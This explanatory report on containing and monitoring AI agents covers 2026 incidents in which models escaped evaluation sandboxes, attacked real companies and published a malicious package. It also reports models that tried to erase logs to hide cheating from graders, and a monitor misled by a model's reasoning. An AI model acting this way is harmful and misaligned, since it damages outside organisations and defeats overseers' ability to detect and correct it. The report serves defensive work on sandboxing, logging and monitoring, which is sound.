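OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough to do, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI also abandoned further training of the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. The penalty can discourage a model from trying again, but it comes after the messages have been sent.

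OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but didn't announce this until 23 October. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three barriers around these models: sandboxes, virtual machines, and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing shouldn't be the only protection for highly capable models.

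Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident OpenAI kept some connections to services for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. When OpenAI used agents to attack its own defences, they found weaknesses in almost every one of these services and gained limited internet access through them. This is strong evidence that operators should treat each permitted service as a possible route to the internet, even if its purpose is unrelated to internet access.

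OpenAI says it has patched the software and tightened the network rules. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it says the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to use or that the monitors would detect.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems after a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI plans to keep live internet access off until its safeguards improve enough to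 justify restoring it, though Engadget notes that the company hasn't explained what improvements that would require.

### Anthropic's default block

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, before these incidents. As part of it, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services, and made others verify each other's identity before communicating. As a result, an agent that takes over one program has fewer services it can try to reach from there.

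A default block covers only the network where it is installed. It did not cover the evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July, which ran in an outside company's environment where internet access had been left open by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. If an evaluation does need the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

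### What confinement costs

A sandbox blocks useful connections as well as dangerous ones. The accounts agent's script can't look up an exchange rate or download a newer library until somebody allows it. For a routine job, the company can usually list what the script needs after a few trial runs. The list is harder to make for a research agent, because nobody knows in advance which sites will be useful.

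The burden on AI developers has been much greater. In July, OpenAI said its new controls would slow its research, and pauses in training then delayed it further. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

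Complete physical separation from the internet would cost even more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said research teams would have to work at data centres around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He doubted the extra security would justify the expense. He may be right about training in general, but a short evaluation of a dangerous ability needs fewer people and machines, so separation might be worthwhile there.

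Confinement can also make a task impossible without anyone noticing. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files that the agent couldn't open without internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the package store. The September agent likewise began testing its network access after its offline search tool failed to help.

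Whoever closes a connection should therefore check that the agent can still do the task, and give it a way to report that it can't. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution before they begin. For the accounts agent, the company could run the statement job once with the network closed. If the script fails because a library is missing, the company can add the library to the store before the agent looks for another way to get it.

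## Testing the controls before relying on them

Running the statement job with the network closed shows that the script can do its work, but it doesn't show that the network is actually closed. A control can be correct in the design but missing from the running system, as happened in the evaluations Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

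Anthropic could have saved a lot of work by checking the internet connection before each test. Afterward, it didn't know exactly which tests had been connected. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of connected tests, which Anthropic found only in August. They included a fourth break-in, from January, about six months before Anthropic disclosed any of the break-ins. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

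### Four checks in order

The company should start by comparing the live configuration with the design. For the accounts agent, somebody should look up which tools the gateway offers, what each token permits and when it expires, which policy version the gateway has loaded, and which addresses the sandbox and package store can reach. They should read these settings from the running systems, since a setup document records only what somebody intended. This check comes first because a mismatch, such as the gateway running an old draft of the policy instead of version 1, makes later test results meaningless.

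Next, the tester should attempt forbidden actions by sending calls to the gateway with the agent's credentials, without involving the model. If the tester instead asks the agent to pay an unknown supplier and the agent declines, the gateway never receives a call and so isn't tested.

The third check is that allowed work still succeeds. A short list of calls, sent to a test copy of the payment service, can cover both:

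| Test call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pay $1 to Brightside Supplies, which isn't on the register | Refuse |
| Pay Penrose Print on Harlow Paper's order | Refuse |
| Pay $481 on an order for $480 | Refuse |
| Change Harlow's bank details | Refuse |
| Pay $100 on an order for $501 | Ask |
| Pay two $400 orders at the same moment, with $4,600 already spent | Allow one, ask about the other |
| Pay an order for $500 in full | Allow |
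| Read an unpaid invoice and flag it for the clerk | Allow |

The tester should record the reason for each refusal and confirm that no money moved. If the test token has expired, the gateway will refuse everything, so the first four rows will look correct, but the last two will show the mistake.

A test copy may also have different settings from the live service, so the company could repeat one refusal test on the live service. It could attempt a $1 payment to an account that it owns but hasn't put on the register, so that the money stays with the company if the control fails.

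Finally, the company should repeat the checks after every change, even one that doesn't seem to affect access, such as a new model or a rebuilt server. Software can run all the checks in a few minutes. The company should also run them every night, because a tool's supplier may change something without notice.

### What Anthropic asked of its testing partners

A sandbox is harder to test than a payment rule because the tester can't list every way out, and a capable agent may find one nobody thought of. In August 2026, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to follow practices that deal with this problem, and it follows the same practices internally.

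Partners should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is isolated. An earlier check isn't enough, because somebody may have rebuilt the environment or opened a connection since then. Anthropic found that models had used misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, although none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first reviews the configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox, so that an escape doesn't become an incident. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, enough for a rare escape to happen.

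Partners should confirm that every task has a solution, because an impossible one encourages agents to look for a way round their limits, as in OpenAI's evaluation. An offline target can also make a task impossible, so partners should check both when they design the task and just before the run.

Finally, partners should write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but an agent that believes the false claim may conclude that everything it can reach is part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in the July incidents. In one of them, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

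A later experiment supports giving agents explicit rules. Anthropic's Siren test, published in November, gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks in deliberately flawed sandboxes, with something useful placed outside them. Agents that got out landed in a second sandbox, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when researchers added a description of it and six rules. The newest models still left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Claude Mythos 5 left in nearly a quarter.

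Siren compared having rules with having none, so it didn't directly test Anthropic's advice about wording. It does show that written rules can't replace a closed connection. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic tells customers in its documentation not to treat a model's behaviour as a security control.

### A thousand clean runs and one bad token

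All 26 of Siren's sandboxes had a way out. The newest models looked or tried to look outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found there in only 0.6% to 1.6%. A tester who counted only misuse would have given these broken sandboxes a score of about 99%.

Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should examine both what an agent did in a test and what the controls would have let it do, because an agent can complete a normal run without using its excess permissions.

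Suppose a developer connects the accounts agent straight to the payment service, with a token that permits payments of any amount to any account, and puts the policy only in the agent's instructions. The company tries the agent on 1,000 test invoices, and it pays the right supplier the right amount every time. These tests don't reveal that the token is too broad, because a correct payment looks the same with a narrow token as with a broad one. A direct call to pay Brightside $1 would have exposed the problem.

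The clean runs do provide some evidence about how often the agent makes a bad payment. If the chance is p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% a run. If the true rate were higher, the company would have had less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no failures. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n. Even 0.3% isn't very reassuring, since an agent that handles 200 invoices a day could make three bad payments in a five-day week.

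The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the company changes the model, the instructions or the tools, the 1,000 runs were of an agent that it no longer uses. Repeated inputs weaken the result too. If the test used 50 different invoices 20 times each, and the agent tends to treat the same invoice the same way, the company has something closer to 50 independent runs and a bound of about 6%.

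An attacker deliberately creates conditions that differ from the test, by searching for wording that fools the agent. If all 1,000 test invoices were genuine, the results put no bound on how often the agent will mishandle a forged one.

The agent may behave differently because it suspects a test. According to Clubic, the four newest models in Siren mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers don't know whether suspicion or training made them careful.

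A direct test of the payment service avoids most of these problems. If the service refuses Brightside because its code checks the register, it will refuse the same call from next year's model, or from an agent that a forger has completely fooled. The result holds until somebody changes the code, its settings or the register. The test doesn't show how often the agent would attempt the call, and the company still needs the ordinary runs to check whether the agent does its job.

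### What a benchmark should report

The developers of the gateways compared earlier mostly reported successful attacks and completed tasks. AgentDojo measures these separately, which Zhou and Zhang consider a good starting point. A buyer choosing between access controls would need at least five results:

- Unauthorised effects that are still possible, whether or not any agent produced them. The token that can pay anyone belongs here.
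- Attack success, with blocked attempts counted separately from attacks that went through. Some tests should assume that the injection works, as ELBA's did.
- Tasks completed, including how often the control refused a permitted way of doing the work.
- Delay, from the checks themselves and from waiting for a person.
- Approvals requested. A system could stop every attack by sending every payment to the finance manager, who would soon stop reading them.

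Scoring is difficult because an agent can often complete a task in several acceptable ways. Zhou and Zhang suggest writing down each task's grant beforehand and comparing the recorded effects with it, so that any plan within the grant can pass. They also want benchmarks to change conditions during a task, for example by withdrawing an approval or making a request time out while two agents share a limit. Successful runs rarely include such events, so ordinary tests miss the failures they cause. Zhou and Zhang have proposed this benchmark but haven't built it.

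### The case for outside testers

People who design a control tend to test it for failures they have already thought of. Outsiders bring different knowledge and have less reason to want the control to pass. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The team first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, which worked about half the time. A tester who knew only conventional software, or only language models, might well have missed this attack.

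Testing by outside partners can itself cause incidents. One partner built the evaluations that led to all four of Anthropic's break-ins, and in August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had exceeded the intended boundaries in tests by two of its partners.

Testers also need enough access to find flaws. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, information and time. Evaluators also may not control what they publish. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

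### The embedded evaluators so far

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. By late November, the promises had led to contracts and some real access, but little that the public could read.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction.

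Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. That seems right, since a firm that hopes to sell more Claude projects has a reason to be lenient.

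METR's November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research began well before the September promise and is separate from it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study does show how much a company can withhold even from a report based on unusually deep access. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

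OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreeing its scope.
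- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This falls well short of employee-level access. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

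The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. As publicly described, they also don't test whether its sandboxes and network limits hold. METR and Redwood's pilot review came closer to testing OpenAI's controls, but it took place before the September promises. Soni and Mehraj also report, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, that the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report.

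## Recording activity and finding what is questionable

Testing shows what the accounts agent could do, but not what it has done with its permissions. If Harlow Paper reports receiving the same $480 twice, the finance manager needs to know who asked for each payment, what the agent had read and why the gateway allowed the payment. She also needs a way to find duplicate payments that no supplier reports.

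### What a log entry should contain

To reconstruct an action, a log entry has to identify the person who asked for it, the agent, the exact version of its model and the grant. It also needs the tool, the arguments, the source of the data, the decision and the result. The gateway's entry for one payment might look like this:

```
ENTRY        48213
TIME         12 November 2026, 10:04:17
PERSON       accounts clerk
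AGENT        accounts agent
MODEL        provider's name for the model, with exact version
GRANT        accounts policy, version 1
APPROVAL     none needed
TOOL         pay
ARGUMENTS    order 3107, supplier 88, $480
DATA SOURCE  order record (trusted)
             invoice 2291, read earlier (untrusted)
CHECKS       order open, supplier on register, within both limits
DECISION     allow
RESULT       paid, with the bank's reference number
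PREVIOUS     hash of entry 48212
```

Each entry should include the model version because a provider may update a model while the agent keeps its name. If one version turns out to be easy to fool, the company can find every payment that version requested. The log should record the result separately from the gateway's decision because a payment that the gateway allows may still fail. If the bank hasn't replied, the gateway should record the result as unknown and add another entry once the outcome is known. It should also record refused calls, since ten refused attempts to pay Brightside may be the only sign of a forged invoice.

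The gateway should write the entry itself. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

Many existing logs leave out important details. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed stored agent runs through software that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the software could do little more than flag risky kinds of action. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

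Shah and Kathrotia tested a fuller record of their own on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. In some of the faulty runs, the agent reused an old approval after the software had returned to an earlier state. Checks based only on a log of tool calls found 16.7% of the faults, while checks based on the full record found 98.3%. Neither set of checks raised a false alarm. The comparison favours the full record, because Shah and Kathrotia designed the record and also chose the faults.

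The extra fields take up little space. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte. Screenshots are the main exception, since archiving them for a thousand steps can take hundreds of megabytes or more.

### Where to keep logs and who may read them

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. The company should keep the log on a separate system where the agent has no account and the gateway can add entries but not change or delete them.

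OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face break-in had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't notice them cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. But on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Such credentials could help an agent interfere with the system meant to detect it, so they should be kept out of agents' reach.

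Chaining the entries makes changes visible. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody changes $480 to $48 in entry 48213, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 48214. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate every later hash, so the company should also send the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps its auditor, each night.

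A chain can't reveal an action that the gateway never handled. For payments, though, the company's bank statement provides an independent record. If a payment appears there but not in the log, either it bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to record it.

Logs contain bank details, employees' questions and sometimes whole documents, so access to them needs limits too. The clerk might see entries for their own requests, the finance manager all payment entries, and a security analyst the full text. The log store should record each time somebody opens an entry.

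To protect privacy, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and a restricted or encrypted store for text that reviewers need in full. The company could also use keyed hashes for account numbers. An ordinary hash of an eight-digit account number gives little protection, because anyone can hash all 100 million possible numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this for anyone without the secret key. An analyst can still see that two payments went to the same account without learning its number.

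Outside reviewers may also need the underlying records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's report. For METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's break-ins, however, Anthropic has agreed to provide transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information.

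How long a company should keep logs depends partly on the law. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but this requirement hasn't taken effect yet, and an agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk. For now, older laws matter more. Tax rules in many countries require a company to keep payment records for years, usually six in the UK, while EU data protection law limits how long it may keep personal data. One way to comply with both is to keep the short payment entries for the full period and delete the conversations sooner.

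Deleting activity records too soon can destroy evidence. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only six months, it might have deleted the transcript of its model's January break-in before finding it in August.

### Rules, patterns and models

Somebody has to look through the log, and no person can read all of it. A monitor is a rule-based program or a model that examines activity and flags or blocks what looks questionable. There are three main kinds:

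| | Fixed rules | Detection of unusual patterns | A model that reads the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Flag any payment within a week of a change to the supplier's bank details | Flag a day when the agent reads 400 register entries, if it normally reads about 40 | Flag a session in which the agent's actions don't fit the clerk's request |
| Advantage | Gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see why | Can catch something nobody thought of | Can take the meaning of a request into account |
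| Weakness | Misses what its author didn't foresee | Flags harmless changes, such as the rush at the end of the year, and treats long-running misuse as normal | Costs more, and misleading text can fool it |

A tripwire is a fixed rule that produces very few false alarms. For example, the company could add a fake supplier to the register and raise an alert whenever anyone tries to open its entry. The supplier appears on no order or invoice, so no legitimate task requires opening the entry, and almost any attempt deserves attention. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with sensors that look for unusual activity on individual machines.

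### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor that blocks actions can prevent harm, but it has to judge each action quickly, before the agent takes the next one. It also interrupts legitimate work when it blocks an action by mistake. A later review can use a slower model and compare a whole week of sessions, but it can't undo harm that has already happened, such as the loss of the $480.

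Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Training needed a modified version, because the model could otherwise learn to evade the classifier.

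Reviewing only a sample saves money but can miss rare events. According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company monitored all the output of some common agent tools used internally, but only 0.2% of certain other internal tool use. If sampling is random, a single bad action at that rate has a one in 500 chance of being reviewed, and a run with 500 bad actions has about a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed. By September, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

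A company may also overlook a system that needs monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms a source of risk in its February report. It thinks the gap very probably caused no additional risk in the real world, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

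### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic had records of its models' break-ins for months before anyone noticed them. It began looking for such incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

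SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an outside partner, Irregular, built the evaluations behind these incidents and the fourth, from January. The model's task in each evaluation was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts set no limits on where it could search.

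| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the stop command didn't work. It then took over an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
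| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after realising that the company was real |

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor that read the transcripts as they grew might have raised the alarm well before the end.

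The July search would have missed the January incident even with a perfect detector, because it didn't include the incident's transcript. Anthropic came across the missing batch of transcripts while collecting material for METR.

The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

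The results of a search also depend on its criteria. Anthropic found the false police tip later, when it was looking for less serious cases.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose Anthropic had a monitor that catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are assumed. For the July search, with six bad runs among 141,006, they would give:

true alarms = 6 × 0.99 ≈ 6

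false alarms = 141,000 × 0.001 = 141

Only about 4% of the alarms would be real. Harmless runs outnumber the known bad ones by more than 23,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms.

People could work through 147 alarms in a week or so. On 481 million transcripts, the same monitor would raise about 481,000 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people. Some of the transcripts record more than a day of activity, so five minutes is probably too little.

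This is why companies screen in stages. They first run a scan that takes little compute to remove most of the transcripts, then check the rest more carefully, and people read only those that the second check flags. If Anthropic's second stage had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts it received, people would have had about 9,200 to read.

Each stage can also miss bad runs. If two successive stages each catch 99% of them and make their mistakes independently, together they catch about 98%.

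The six bad runs are only the known cases. If the 141,006 runs included others that nobody found, the true rate of bad runs was higher and the search was less reliable than it seemed. Six cases are far too few to establish that a monitor catches 99% of bad runs. To measure a monitor's catch rate, a company has to add test cases with known answers. For the accounts agent, it could plant forged invoices and count how many the monitor flags.

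### What written reasoning can and can't reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal intentions that their actions alone don't. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the graders. Its monitors now examine models' reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity during training and evaluations, and it aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate when it already understood the incident.

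Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its existing monitors on the three incidents it had found in July. The results for auto mode, the classifier in Claude Code, and for the offline monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, were very different:

| Model | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions, or about 50% without the reasoning |
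| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as permitted. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input solved this problem but would have hidden the only useful evidence against the internal research model. A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and review a case if either run flags it. This would cost more and produce more false alarms.

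Anthropic also found that the classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three attacks. But it doesn't use them in cyber evaluations, because they would flag too much of the work the model is supposed to do. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, though Anthropic built them after the incidents and with sandbox escapes in mind.

Mythos 5's reasoning did not reliably reflect the evidence it had seen. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

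Anthropic had made a mistake similar to its monitor's. In July it said that Claude had believed the real targets were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Training can make reasoning even less informative. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. Anthropic tries not to train on models' reasoning for a similar reason, but found in 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. A monitor that reads reasoning is therefore useful alongside one that checks actions, but is a poor replacement for it.

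### Watching an account across many conversations

A provider also has to look for misuse by its customers, and a customer can spread an attack over many conversations. They might ask how to scan a network on Monday, how to get past a login on Tuesday and how to copy a database on Wednesday. Each question alone is weak evidence of an attack, so the provider can combine the evidence from all of an account's conversations.

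Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an honest user's conversations and 20% of a misuser's, and that each user has 20 conversations a month. The provider could review an account after one flag or wait for several:

| Review the account after | Misusers found | Honest users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 99% | 18% |
| At least four flags | 59% | 0.004% |

Among a million honest users, the lower threshold would flag about 180,000 in a month and the higher one about 40. The higher threshold would miss many misusers in any one month but might catch them later if they continued.

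This calculation assumes that one flag doesn't make another more likely. But a professional penetration tester might trigger the classifier every day, so the provider also has to consider the work described in the customer's application.

A misuser might also open several accounts and keep each one below the threshold. The provider can look for links between accounts, such as the same payment card or unusually similar requests. But colleagues may share a company card, so a link justifies a closer look but is not enough for a suspension.

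The company can also look for patterns across its own agent's sessions. If three employees each ask the accounts agent to pay for a small order from the same new supplier, each session may look normal on its own. A monitor that groups payments by supplier would detect the sudden increase.

### Who does the work

Monitoring needs people as well as software, and one of them must have the authority to stop the agent. For the accounts agent, the company might organise the work like this:

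1. Fixed rules and a check for unusual patterns screen every log entry.
2. A model reads the flagged sessions in full and sets aside those with a clear innocent explanation.
3. An analyst reads the rest each morning, or immediately if an alert is urgent.
4. The finance manager owns the agent. She or a named deputy can stop it at any hour without asking the people who want the backlog cleared.

Anthropic uses a similar process for its internal traffic. According to its August report, automatic monitors and a second-stage filter left about 50 runs a week for researchers to read.

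OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity, and the most severe alerts reach someone at any hour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, by contrast, staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. OpenAI is also specifying who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart.

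Analysts can make mistakes too, especially when they have too much to read. By spring 2026, problems in Anthropic's training environments were arriving faster than staff could handle them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The accounts company could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check a sample.

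It is hard for outsiders to judge from published figures how well such a process works. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flag independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

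GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor and the share of simulated attacks that reach human review. These can make a large difference. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the attacks it sees, but the company monitors only 80% of its traffic and a second filter keeps only 90% of the real cases. The share of attacks that reach an analyst is then:

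0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 68%

The analyst may still dismiss some of those by mistake.

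## Stopping, revoking and reporting

Suppose the analyst gets an alert at 14:03 that the accounts agent has tried to open the register entry of the fake supplier that serves as a tripwire. The gateway blocked the attempt, but the agent is still working through the day's invoices. The company has to contain the agent without destroying the evidence of what it did.

### Six steps and who decides

| Step | What the company does | Who decides |
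|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the action | Has the gateway refuse the agent's new calls and hold any that are waiting | The finance manager or her deputy, at any hour |
| 2. Cut access | Revokes the agent's tokens and closes its sandbox's network connections | The analyst |
| 3. Preserve evidence | Copies the sandbox's files and memory, and turns off automatic deletion | The analyst |
| 4. Find related runs | Searches the log for sessions that used the same invoice, model version, token or helper | The analyst |
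| 5. Tell those affected | Contacts the bank, the suppliers and the model's provider | The finance manager, with a lawyer advising on legal reports |
| 6. Restore access in steps | Allows reading first, then payments that she approves one by one, then the normal limits | The finance manager, once the analyst has found and fixed the cause |

The gateway should stop the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand an instruction to stop. Step 3 overrides the sandbox setting that deletes everything except the result when a job ends. The steps should be taken in order, with one exception: if a payment already looks wrong, the finance manager should phone the bank at once, without waiting for the lawyer or the log search.

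OpenAI's response to the takeover of its package store shows why the later steps matter. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But it resumed its cyber evaluations two days later, before its incident response leaders knew about the message board, and agents were soon back on the internet. If OpenAI had restarted with a few closely watched runs, it might have found the remaining route before hundreds of agents could use it.

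Whether to stop before checking an alert depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, H the harm the agent could do while somebody checks, and C the cost of stopping it for that time if the alert is false. Stopping first is better when:

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (H + C)

Suppose the check takes an hour, during which the agent could send $2,000 that the company would never recover, and a needless stop costs $50 of the clerk's time. Stopping the agent is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 50 / 2,050, or about 2.4%, so the finance manager should stop it even if 97 out of 100 such alerts are false.

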